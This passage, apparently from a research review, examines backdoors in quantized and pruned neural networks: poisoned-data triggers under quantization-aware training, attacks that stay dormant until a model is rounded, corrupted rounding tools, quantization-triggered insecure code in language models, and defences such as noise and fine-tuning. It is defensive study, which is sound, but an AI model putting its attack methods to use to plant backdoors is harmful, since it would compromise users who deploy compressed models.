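It's hard to conclude much about QAT from this. The extra matrices were trained with rounded weights that weren't used when the model ran, whereas QAT uses the same rounding during training and afterwards. Training also stopped after 200 steps of 128 examples, about 41% of one pass through the data, so the differences may partly reflect how far each model had got.

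The best evidence for images is still the previous section's experiment, in which prepared attackers' ResNet-18 backdoors kept working at 4 bits. QAT on poisoned data minimises a similar loss, so it should give a similar result.

### How a 4-bit neuron learns a trigger

A single neuron is enough to show why. Suppose it computes the score

$$z = 2x+\hat w\,p$$

where $x$ is 1 for images of the target class and −1 for all others, and $p$ is 1 if the image has a white patch and 0 if not. The neuron gives the target label with probability $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weight $\hat w$ must lie on a 4-bit grid that runs from −4 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. It starts at zero, so the neuron ignores the patch.

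Now let 10% of the training images be poisoned, with $x=-1$, $p=1$ and the target label. The gradient of the usual loss for one example with label $y$ (1 for the target, 0 otherwise) is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat w}=(\sigma(z)-y)\,p$$

Clean images have $p=0$, so only the poisoned ones change the weight, and they all increase it. With the straight-through estimator and a learning rate of 1, each training step adds $0.1\,(1-\sigma(\hat w-2))$ to the master copy $w$. The table shows each point at which the rounded weight changes, with the weight on $x$ held fixed.

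| Training step | Master weight | Rounded weight | Score with patch | Probability of target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 16 | 1.27 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 24 | 1.76 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 34 | 2.26 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 47 | 2.76 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 66 | 3.27 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

With rounding to the coarse grid, the backdoor works from step 34 instead of step 29, and clean accuracy never changes.

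The grid does limit how much one pixel value can contribute. If the trigger changes a value by only 4 levels out of 255, even the largest weight adds 0.055 to the score, far short of the 2 it has to overcome. But a faint trigger can cover all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 37 such changes at the largest weight are enough.

Real networks may learn the trigger very early in training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) observed that the loss on poisoned examples drops abruptly in the first few epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on clean examples falls steadily. This is a problem for the common practice of starting QAT from a network already trained at full precision, because the backdoor is likely to be in place before any rounding begins. Their defence sets aside the examples whose loss falls suspiciously early and later trains the network to unlearn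 them. The method does not depend on precision, so a user could combine it with QAT.

Research on *adversarial patches*, which attackers design to fool networks that have no backdoor, supports the same conclusion. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested networks at several precisions, including some trained with QAT. It found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks resist small changes spread over the pixels better than 32-bit networks do, but patches still succeed more than 70% of the time at 2 bits. A backdoor should be easier for the attacker, since the network has trained on the patch.

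### Backdoors in heavily pruned networks

A low-precision network also has less capacity, and one might hope that it has no room for a backdoor after learning its main task. Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RIBAC*, tested a version of this idea with pruning. Their attacker receives a clean, fully trained network and has the job of compressing it. The attacker chooses the weights $W$, a mask $M$ that decides which weights to keep, and the trigger $\tau$, all to minimise

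$$\mathcal{L}(W\odot M,\;x,\;y)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(W\odot M,\;\text{clip}(x+\tau),\;t)$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, the second is the loss on triggered ones, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The trigger may change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. Phan and colleagues got the best results by first learning the mask and trigger with the weights frozen, then tuning the weights and trigger with the mask fixed. The first stage alone gave very high attack success.

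At the strongest setting, the network keeps only one weight in 32.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before pruning | After ordinary pruning (two methods) | After the attacker's pruning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 91.5%, 93.1% | 91.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 99.1% | 97.3%, 97.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.1% | 55.6%, 53.4% | 54.0% | 99.7% |

The backdoor barely reduces accuracy beyond the loss from pruning alone. Keeping one in every 32 of the 32-bit weights saves about as much memory as storing every weight in one bit, ignoring the space for the mask. A 4-bit network therefore probably has enough capacity for a backdoor. But the surviving weights have full precision, so the experiment doesn't test whether coarse weights can represent the trigger.

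Phan and colleagues also compared ways of combining pruning with the existing WaNet attack, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The attacker wanted the network to give each triggered image the label after its true one. On CIFAR-10, a network that learned the backdoor first and then had 31 of every 32 weights pruned had 39.1% clean accuracy and 38.9% attack success. A randomly initialised sparse network that learned the task and the backdoor together reached 89.3% and 88.6%. Compressing a finished network damaged the backdoor and the normal behaviour equally, while training under the sparsity constraint preserved both. QAT on poisoned data resembles the second case, since it also trains the network under a constraint.

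Phan and colleagues' attack beats these baselines by up to 46 points in attack success, but the comparison isn't quite fair. WaNet uses a single trigger, so the network has to recognise the image before it can give the next label, and attack success can hardly exceed clean accuracy. Phan and colleagues use a different trigger for each target label, so the network only has to recognise the trigger.

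### Triggers that poisoned labels cannot install

A network can't learn every trigger from poisoned data, whatever its precision. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for triggers that are computationally hard to learn. The argument is short. Let $V(x)$ be the trigger function, equal to 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for others. The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs with $V$ and trains a model on it. Anyone can then run the model on a new input and see whether the backdoor fires. Write $h_S(x)$ for the result. If the model misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires wrongly on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the rest, then

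$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

So a training run that installs $V$ is an efficient method for learning $V$ from examples. If no efficient method exists, no efficient training run can install the trigger. The theorem also implies that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and reconstruct the trigger function.

The theorem's main assumption is that the secret enters only through the labels. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the secret, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work. The attacker may choose that distribution. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who picks special training inputs to reveal a secret key piece by piece, or who keeps the correct labels and hides information in the images.

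Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger function was

$$V_w(x)=1\;\text{ if }\;\langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\,\ge\,512$$

For an easy trigger, the secret $w$ picks out one position in the list, and the backdoor fires when the number there is at least 512. For a hard trigger, all 16 entries of $w$ are random. The models' training data included 10,000 triggered lists. Accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on triggered lists and its accuracy on untriggered lists, so guessing scores 50%.

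| Model | Easy trigger, new lists | Hard trigger, new lists | Hard trigger, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 51% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 50% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 51% | 87% |

With the hard trigger, the models memorised most of their training examples but learned no rule that worked on new ones. Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment only shows that gradient training failed to learn this trigger, which is what matters to a user worried about poisoned data.

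Other tests used more familiar triggers. When the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text, the defender needed about as many examples to reconstruct the rule as the attacker needed to install it. Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, succeeded 76% to 89% of the time, and defenders could reconstruct their triggers with 80% to 88% accuracy.

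The hard trigger also depends on fine detail. Adding 1 to any number in the list shifts the weighted sum by a random-looking amount, which flips the answer about half the time on average. But a trigger can be hard to learn without depending on fine detail. Gradient training would probably also fail on the checksum over signs described earlier, which uses only coarse information. Conversely, a fixed pattern that brightens the whole image by one level is extremely fine but may well be learnable.

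Low precision is more useful to someone who receives a model from a stranger than to someone who trains from scratch with untampered code, because the stranger may have planted a trigger function that depends on exact values. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker inserts signature checkers and secret keys by directly setting weights, code or random numbers, so a user who trains from scratch with untampered code is already mostly safe from them. That user mainly faces triggers that a network can learn, and a network trained with QAT will usually learn them too.

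Training from scratch and rounding afterwards is also risky if the training data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh et al., 2024) describes how an attacker with no knowledge of the model can design data that gives it a backdoor, which becomes active when the user quantizes the model.

### Narrow triggers

Some attacks deliberately train the network to respond only to a precise trigger. With ordinary patch backdoors, a dimmer or partly covered patch often works too, which helps scanners such as Neural Cleanse find a rough copy of the trigger. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) makes the trigger narrower by adding training images that carry a noisy version of it and have the correct label. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with partly masked triggers. The network then has to learn to respond to the exact trigger and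 ignore similar ones.

Rounding the inputs can undo this. Suppose the patch has the value 200 and the noisy versions range from 196 to 204. On a grid of 16 levels, 17 apart, all of these values round to 204, so the network receives identical patches with conflicting labels. If the attacker uses three noisy copies for every exact one, the loss is lowest when the network gives the target label a probability of only a quarter, and the backdoor fails. If the attacker uses two exact copies for every noisy one, that probability is two thirds, and the backdoor works but is no longer narrow. An attacker who knows the grid can avoid this by using larger noise.

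With rounded weights, the timing matters more. Take a unit that detects a patch of brightness $p$ between 0 and 1 and fires when

$$9.7\,p-9.2>0$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.95. If the layer's 4-bit step is 1.5, the weight 9.7 rounds to 9.0. The left side is then at most −0.2, and the unit never fires. Post-training rounding has removed the backdoor. In QAT on the *poisoned* data, however, the missed triggers would show up in the loss, and the constant could shift from −9.2 to −8.5. The unit would fire above 0.94, almost exactly as before. In QAT on *clean* data, nothing would push the constant back.

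Rounding a finished model should therefore break narrow triggers more easily than ordinary ones, and QAT on poisoned data should largely remove that fragility. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Fine-tuning a received model

QAT on clean data may not remove a backdoor already present in a downloaded model. In the single-neuron example, clean images have $p=0$, so the gradient for the backdoor's weight is exactly zero, with or without rounding, and no amount of clean data will change the weight.

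Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually remove the backdoor, and rounding changes the timing only a little. If the user starts from the master weight of 3.27 and fine-tunes at full precision with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, the backdoor fails after about 9,800 steps, or 25 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. At 4 bits with the same settings, it works only about half the time after about 7,500 steps and fails completely after about 12,500.

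Weights in a real network usually serve both the main task and the backdoor, so training on clean data does change them, but often too little to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes backdoored models as stuck in a region of the weight space where the backdoor keeps working and which is hard to leave by ordinary fine-tuning, even with all the available clean data. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors* (2024) gives a similar reason why backdoors that stay dormant at full precision are hard to remove. Such a model already fits clean data well, so fine-tuning hardly changes the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

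The remedy suggested in the detoxification work is to move the weights further from their starting values. This is perhaps the best argument for QAT on a received model, since a 4-bit grid forces the weights to move considerably. But rounding doesn't move them in any particular direction, and the mixed results for finished models at 4 bits suggest that distance alone isn't a reliable defence.

An attacker can even prevent fine-tuning from changing any weights by using the majority vote described earlier from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The vote is taken over three identical copies of an on-off network, which keeps every gradient at zero.

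Rounding disturbs the model once, at the start, and an attacker can prepare for this by building the copies from small whole-number weights that lie on the quantization grid. The effect of the training that follows depends on the code. Ordinary QAT applies the straight-through estimator only to the rounding operations, so the attacker's on-off units still have zero gradients and QAT amounts to rounding the model once.

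Code for binary networks usually applies the estimator to on-off units as well, so gradients reach all three copies. Because the copies are identical, they all change in the same way, and the vote no longer protects anything. This removes the guarantee, but the gradients still come only from clean examples, so the user still faces the ordinary problem that the loss doesn't measure the backdoor.

This attack is also rather easy to notice, because few modern classifiers consist of on-off units and a training loss that never changes is unusual.

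### Separating rounding from retraining

If fine-tuning a backdoored model with QAT removes the backdoor, the removal may be due entirely to the clean data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which uses a particular person's voice as the trigger, shows how much the effect of clean fine-tuning can vary. Fine-tuning the speech-recognition model Whisper-medium on clean recordings, without quantization, reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 0% and 2.3%. In a second system, based on Qwen2.5-3B, one of the same clean datasets only reduced it from 46.5% to 32.5%. If QAT were tested on Whisper alone, it would appear to remove the backdoor even if quantization contributed nothing. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on the planted Sparse Backdoor described earlier varied just as much, depending on the network and dataset.

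A proper experiment needs four versions of each backdoored model. All four should start from the same weights and train on the same clean images in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

| Fine-tuning | Run at full precision | Run at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Without rounding | Effect of clean data alone | Clean data, then post-training rounding |
| With rounding | QAT's master weights, left unrounded | Normal QAT |

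The difference between the two cells in the right-hand column is the effect of including rounding in the training loop, and the difference along the top row is the effect of rounding itself. Comparing normal QAT only with the untouched model mixes both effects with that of the clean data. The same design works for training from scratch on poisoned data. If the reasoning above is right, normal QAT will often have a higher attack success rate in that setting than post-training rounding.

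The experiment should include a plain patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, a narrow trigger and a planted trigger that needs exact weights, because the theory predicts different results for them. It also needs many networks. If attack success has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across random seeds, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 35 networks per condition. Clean accuracy must be similar in the conditions being compared, because general damage to a classifier can also remove its backdoor.

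Attack success alone can hide a backdoor that is only just inactive. Hussain and colleagues call these *lurking* trojans. For a language model, they add up the probability of the attacker's output tokens, $T_P$, over all $K$ steps of the answer:

$$PS=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in T_P}p_t^{(k)}$$

For an image classifier, the equivalent is the probability it assigns to the target label on triggered images. In the single-neuron example, that probability is already 38% at step 16, when the attack success rate is zero. If QAT fine-tuning lowers the probability only to that level, a slightly stronger trigger or a little more poisoned training could restore the backdoor.

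## Attacks that quantization switches on

An attacker who expects the user to quantize a model can prepare one that behaves normally at full precision but acquires a working backdoor when quantized. This *quantization-activated backdoor* is probably the most serious objection to using low precision as a defence, which assumes that rounding can only damage a backdoor. A user who tests the full-precision model will find it harmless, then activate the backdoor by quantizing the model for protection.

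As argued earlier, rounding erases fine numerical detail in the weights, but here that helps the attacker. The backdoor is coarse enough to survive rounding. Fine detail suppresses it at full precision, so erasing that detail activates it.

### One weight near a rounding boundary

The single neuron from the previous section, with its 4-bit grid in steps of 0.5, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the patch adds its weight $w$ to the score for the attacker's label, and the rest of the triggered image adds −2.4. The neuron outputs the attacker's label if the total is above zero. The other weights already lie on the grid, so rounding changes only $w$.

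| Weight $w$ | Score at full precision | Weight after rounding | Score after rounding | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | −0.20 | 2.0 | −0.40 | never active |
| 2.30 | −0.10 | 2.5 | +0.10 | active only after rounding |
| 2.45 | +0.05 | 2.5 | +0.10 | always active |

Any weight between 2.25 and 2.4 gives a dormant backdoor. Before rounding, the weight is too small to outweigh the −2.4, but it rounds up to 2.5, which is large enough.

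A careful tester would notice an attack that relies on a single weight, because the patch already raises the probability of the attacker's label from 8% to 48% at full precision. An 8-bit grid also limits such an attack more, because its steps are much smaller and rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. Real attacks therefore spread the effect over many weights.

An attacker who chooses a network's weights also controls their rounding errors, and can make those errors add up. A 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels sums 576 weighted inputs. If each input is 1, the quantization step is 0.005 and the rounding errors are random, most of the errors cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.035. If the attacker chooses the weights so that every error has the same sign, the sum can change by up to 1.44, about 40 times as much. The earlier estimate that 8-bit rounding barely affects a confident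 network relied on the errors cancelling, so it may not hold for weights chosen by an attacker.

### Training two versions of one network

Four groups published attacks of this kind in 2021. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) imagined a public repository that scans every uploaded model for backdoors. A developer downloads a model that passed the scan, quantizes it for a phone and checks its accuracy, but doesn't scan it again.

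The attacker trains the network with a form of QAT. Ordinary QAT makes the rounded network work as well as possible, but the attacker's loss covers both the full-precision and rounded versions and trains them to label triggered images differently. The full-precision version must label every image correctly, with or without the trigger, while the rounded version must label clean images correctly and give triggered images the attacker's label.

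Tian and colleagues used a white square as the trigger and quantized the models to 8 bits with PyTorch's standard tools. At full precision, the backdoored networks still labelled at least 91% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly. After quantization, the attack usually worked, but its success varied widely between training runs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the success rate averaged 80.0%, with a spread of 37.2 percentage points. The spread would be similar if every run had either succeeded or failed completely, so most runs probably produced a nearly perfect backdoor and a few produced almost none. This variation gives users little protection, because an attacker can quantize each model privately and publish one whose backdoor works.

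Ma and colleagues first tried a similar joint objective and found it unstable because its goals conflict, so they split the training into two stages. The attacker first trains an ordinary backdoored network, which keeps its backdoor when rounded, then fine-tunes the full-precision weights until the backdoor no longer works at full precision. During the second stage, no weight may move far enough to round to a different level, so the rounded network stays the same and keeps its backdoor.

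The table compares the two methods on the networks and datasets that both groups used. The figures are attack success rates, with the spread between runs where the paper reports it.

| Dataset | Network | Tian and colleagues, 8 bits | Ma and colleagues, full precision | Ma and colleagues, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 0.81% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.0% ± 37.2 | 0.63% | 99.71% |
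| GTSRB | VGG16 | 88.1% ± 19.8 | 0.41% | 98.79% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 0.25% | 99.84% |

Ma and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 and the MNIST digits. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, the attack's success rate was at most 1.04% before rounding and at least 98.79% afterwards. Each 8-bit model's accuracy on clean inputs was within 0.3 percentage points of that of an 8-bit model without the backdoor. They quantized these models with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones and small devices, and the attack also worked on PyTorch Mobile. When they reported the attack to Google, the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software couldn't fix the problem, because it comes from post-training quantization in general.

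A user may be able to weaken the attack by calibrating the network on images unlike its training data. This reduced the average success of Tian and colleagues' earlier attack from 88.1% to 56.5% for VGG16 on traffic signs. But Ma and colleagues' attack on a CIFAR-10 network still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, even when they calibrated the network on traffic signs. Their attack hides the backdoor in the rounding of the weights, which doesn't depend on the calibration images.

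### Several precisions at once

Hong and colleagues included several bit-widths in the loss so that the attack on a single model would work whichever of those precisions a user chose. The table gives the attack success rate at each precision, followed by the clean accuracy at 4 bits of the attacked network and of a network trained without the attack and rounded the same way.

| Dataset | Network | Success at full precision | Success at 8 bits | Success at 4 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits, attacked | Accuracy at 4 bits, honest |
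|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 81.6% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 79.8% | 66.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 34.5% | 32.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 44.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 14.8% | 2.0% |

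On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 9–29% at full precision to 96–100% at 4 bits. A network with no backdoor would score about 10% on this measure, so the backdoors in ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 were almost completely dormant at full precision, while the one in VGG16 was already partly active.

VGG16 on CIFAR-10 was also the only failure at 8 bits, where the success rate hardly changed. Ma and colleagues reached a success rate of 99.35% with the same type of network on the same dataset, so VGG16 is not immune to such attacks. The attack probably failed here because the joint training did not separate two versions of the network whose weights were nearly identical.

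In all six cases, the attacked network was 2 to 13 percentage points more accurate at 4 bits than the clean one, probably because the attacker had included rounding in its training. As with the prepared backdoors described earlier, a user who chose the most accurate 4-bit model would tend to get the backdoored one.

The attack can still work if the user rounds somewhat differently from what the attacker expected. Some software uses one step size for a whole layer, and some uses a separate one for each channel. Hong and colleagues found that attacks prepared for separate steps also worked with a shared step, but attacks prepared for a shared step did not work with separate ones. An attacker would therefore prepare for separate steps, which are the default in the popular frameworks.

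An attack of this kind doesn't need a trigger in the input, because quantization itself acts as the trigger. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.2% before it was rounded to 8 bits and 10.0%, no better than guessing, afterwards. In another experiment, they made rounded networks misclassify one particular image without changing the image.

The remaining 2021 paper, *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, reports success rates near 100% for a similar attack, although Ma and colleagues give its worst result as 82.0%, for a VGG13 that classifies skin images. It also warns about ready-made quantized models that users download, and found almost no working way to check them.

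Other kinds of compression can also activate a backdoor. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, the attacker trains a network whose backdoor becomes active when the user replaces the final layer with a low-rank approximation. On CIFAR-10, reducing the rank of that layer from 10 to 8 raised attack success from about 10% to 96–98% in three networks. For one image in a ResNet-18 prepared for pruning, the paper's margin bound guaranteed that removing up to 10% of the weights would not change the label, and the label changed at 17%.

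### Trying to remove a dormant backdoor

Scanning the full-precision model is unlikely to help, because it contains no working backdoor. When Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on nine such models, it flagged only one and identified the wrong labels. Tian and colleagues' advice to test the model in the form that will be deployed is sound but not sufficient, because Neural Cleanse found only four of the nine backdoors in the 8-bit versions. Testing the deployed form can also be slow. On Ma and colleagues' computer, a TensorFlow Lite model took about six seconds to classify one image, because the processor wasn't designed for that kind of integer arithmetic.

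Hong and colleagues first tried to remove the backdoor from their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with quantization methods designed to preserve accuracy. With OCS, which handles outliers in the weights, and ACIQ, which handles outliers in the activations, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time at 8 bits and more than 70% of the time at 4 bits. OMSE, which chooses step sizes that minimise the squared rounding error, reduced the success rate to about 25%, but the rate was 88% when they turned off the clipping of activations. OMSE's effect therefore seems to depend on clipping unusually large activations, and an attacker could probably learn to avoid producing them.

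They also tested a more advanced method that uses second derivatives of the loss to find which weights are most sensitive to rounding. They credit it with "some resilience" in their introduction, but in the experiment they report, a network prepared for the accuracy attack still fell to 9% accuracy at 4 bits. They didn't test this method against the backdoor.

Adding random noise about as large as the rounding errors to the weights before rounding left the backdoor with a success rate of 97.8% at 8 bits. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that a little noise disabled the backdoor in their ResNet-50 and VGG16 without much loss of accuracy, because it moved many weights to a neighbouring quantization level. More noise restored the backdoor by cancelling the fine adjustments that had hidden it. With still more noise, the backdoor failed again, but clean accuracy collapsed too.

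Ma and colleagues recommend noise as a simple defence, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much to add. Clean accuracy stays about the same while the backdoor disappears and returns, and the user can't measure attack success without the trigger.

Fine-tuning every layer on a small part of the training data was the only defence that worked consistently in Hong and colleagues' tests. It reduced attack success to 11.0% at 8 bits and 10.3% at 4 bits, about the rate expected from a network with no backdoor. They suggest that the attack moves the network into an unstable region of the loss surface and that fine-tuning moves it back out.

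The single-neuron example shows how this could happen. A weight of 2.30 rounds to 2.5, but it rounds to 2.0 once it falls below 2.25. Weight decay does this in about 440 steps with the same training settings as in the previous section, which is little more than one pass through CIFAR-10. The ordinary backdoor, with a weight of 3.27, needed about 7,500 steps to lose half its effect at 4 bits. But in a real network, some weights keep the backdoor dormant at full precision by counteracting it, and then round towards zero when the network is quantized. Shrinking those weights could activate the backdoor.

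Fine-tuning is therefore not guaranteed to remove a dormant backdoor, and *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors*, discussed in the previous section, describes such backdoors as hard to remove this way. Hong and colleagues' positive result comes from one type of network, one dataset and their own version of the attack.

Retraining only part of the network is a weaker defence. Hong and colleagues took networks they had attacked on Tiny ImageNet and retrained just the last layer for CIFAR-10. Networks prepared for the accuracy attack scored about 74% at full precision but 20% to 24% after quantization, while an unattacked network still scored 71% at 4 bits. In the backdoored network, the trigger no longer produced the attacker's chosen label, but the network still assigned 70% of triggered images to a single class.

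Hong and colleagues point out that retraining requires data and computing power, and that a user with both could train a low-precision network from scratch instead. For users with neither, later researchers developed repairs such as EFRAP, which change how the software rounds each weight.

### Attackers who control only some of the training

All these attackers supply the finished model, but the attack is also possible when you train your own. Hong and colleagues simulated *federated learning*, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Five of the 100 participants were malicious. They behaved normally for about 2,000 rounds, until the model was reasonably accurate, and then sent updates that favoured a dormant backdoor. After 350 more rounds, attack success had risen from 20% to 81% at 4 bits but stayed below 20% at full precision.

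Huynh and colleagues presented an attack at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024 that does not require the attacker to take part in training. The attacker only supplies poisoned data and knows nothing about the user's model. To design the trigger pattern, the attacker alternates between training a substitute model and training a second network that generates the pattern, until the pattern works as intended. The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, photographs of celebrities' faces and a ten-class part of ImageNet.

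This attacker has less control than the 2021 attackers, because the resulting weights also depend on the user's architecture, random seed and training settings.

### Corrupting the rounding step

In the attacks described so far, the attacker tampers with the model's weights, and normal rounding then activates the backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (October 2025) describes QURA, an attack that instead starts with a clean full-precision model and corrupts the quantization software. The attacker might run an online quantization service or slip malicious code into an open-source tool.

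Some good quantization tools round certain weights to the farther of the two neighbouring levels because this preserves accuracy better, and QURA uses the same freedom to create a backdoor. In the 4-bit example from the start, a weight of 0.212 lies between the levels 0.181 and 0.272. The nearest is 0.181, but the corrupted tool can round to 0.272 if that helps the backdoor. It does this for weights that matter a lot to the backdoor and little to clean accuracy, then rounds the other weights to compensate for the damage.

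The tool also designs the trigger, using the user's unlabelled calibration images (512 for CIFAR-10). The attack on a 4-bit ResNet-18 succeeded 87.8% of the time with a designed patch of 6 by 6 pixels, compared with 3.3% for an undesigned patch of the same size. Corrupt rounding therefore can't easily attach a backdoor to an arbitrary pattern.

In the table, each accuracy cell gives the clean accuracy after honest rounding and then after QURA.

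| Network | Dataset | Accuracy at 4 bits | Success at 4 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits | Success at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 91.4% | 87.8% | 92.1% → 88.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% → 53.4% | 78.5% | 53.4% → 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% → 89.7% | 99.9% | 91.1% → 90.5% | 61.3% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.2% → 51.1% | 89.9% | 50.7% → 41.1% | 98.5% |
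| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 97.3% | over 99.9% | 97.5% → 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Vision transformer | Tiny ImageNet | 67.5% → 73.2% | over 99.9% | 73.7% → 74.7% | 98.1% |

At 4 bits, QURA worked well and barely reduced accuracy. At 8 bits, the results for the two convolutional networks in the table were either weak or easy to notice. The ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet reached 95.3% attack success, but its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%. An 8-bit grid gives this attacker less room to alter the weights, so a defender worried about QURA should prefer finer rounding, the opposite of what the original proposal recommends.

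Finer rounding didn't protect the vision transformer. The paper attributes this partly to the transformer's larger number of weights per layer, which fits the calculation above, since many small errors with the same sign can add up to a large one. But the Tiny ImageNet figures slightly exaggerate the effect of rounding, because the trigger already fooled the original transformer 30.9% of the time. At 8 bits, the attack on the language model BERT succeeded between 94% and 99.9% of the time on four tasks and just over 70% of the time on two others. On one of those two, classifying film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 63.3%.

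Someone who still has the full-precision model can compare its weights with the rounded ones, as the paper suggests. Rounding to the nearest level moves no weight inside the grid's range by more than half a step. In the example, 0.212 would have moved by 0.060, which is more than the half step of 0.045. This check also flags legitimate tools that sometimes round the other way, so it works best if the user expects nearest rounding. Such a user could also repeat the rounding with code they trust.

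### Large language models

Similar attacks work on large language models, where quantization can switch on bad behaviour without a trigger phrase. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked a popular family of formats for running models on home computers. Their three models produced insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often after quantization. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only a small add-on for an untampered model and doesn't need to know how the user will quantize it.

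### Which users are exposed

A user's exposure depends on who controls the weights, the data and the rounding software.

| Attack | Who is exposed |
|---|---|
| Tian, Hong, Ma and their colleagues | Users who receive a full-precision model and round it |
| Hong and colleagues' federated version | Users who train a model together with strangers and round it |
| Huynh and colleagues | Users who train on untrusted data and round afterwards |
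| QURA | Users who let an untrusted tool or service round their model, or download a model that somebody else has quantized |

A user who runs QAT from random starting weights, with trusted data and trusted tools, isn't exposed to any of these attacks. QAT isn't the reason, because with no attacker involved at any stage, rounding a finished model would be just as safe.

QAT has an advantage when the data might be poisoned. Its loss is computed on the rounded network, and if the user also tests that network, rounding can't switch on a backdoor after testing. The poison may still install an ordinary backdoor, but it will be active in the network the user tests, so a scanner has some chance of finding it.

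The advantage is smaller if QAT starts with a full-precision model from an untrusted source. The training program rounds the weights in its first forward pass, which activates any backdoor prepared for that quantization grid. Testing on clean images won't reveal the backdoor. Further training may remove it, as fine-tuning did for Hong and colleagues, but they fine-tuned at full precision, and nobody seems to have tested whether QAT also works. Trusted data and tools are therefore not enough if the starting weights are untrusted.

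A corrupted conversion tool could still alter the rounding after an otherwise safe QAT run. But the network used the rounded weights during training, so the user can compare them with the weights in the deployed file. The converter may make documented changes, such as merging layers, and the user should investigate any difference these don't explain.

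## Trials of defences that change how weights are rounded

A quantization-activated backdoor works only if the weights round to the levels its attacker expected. Rounding some of them differently may produce a low-precision model in which the backdoor stays dormant. Several defences use this idea, and most need much less data and computation than retraining.

### Adding noise before rounding

Ma and colleagues proposed the simplest repair, which is to add a small random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every full-precision weight before quantizing the model as usual. This requires no data or training. A little noise disabled their backdoor, but more noise brought it back.

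In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested three noise levels against two other attacks, one by Hong and colleagues and the other an image version of an attack that Egashira and colleagues built for language models. The table shows the results for ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent, and the column headings give the standard deviation of the noise.

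| Dataset, attack and precision | No noise | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
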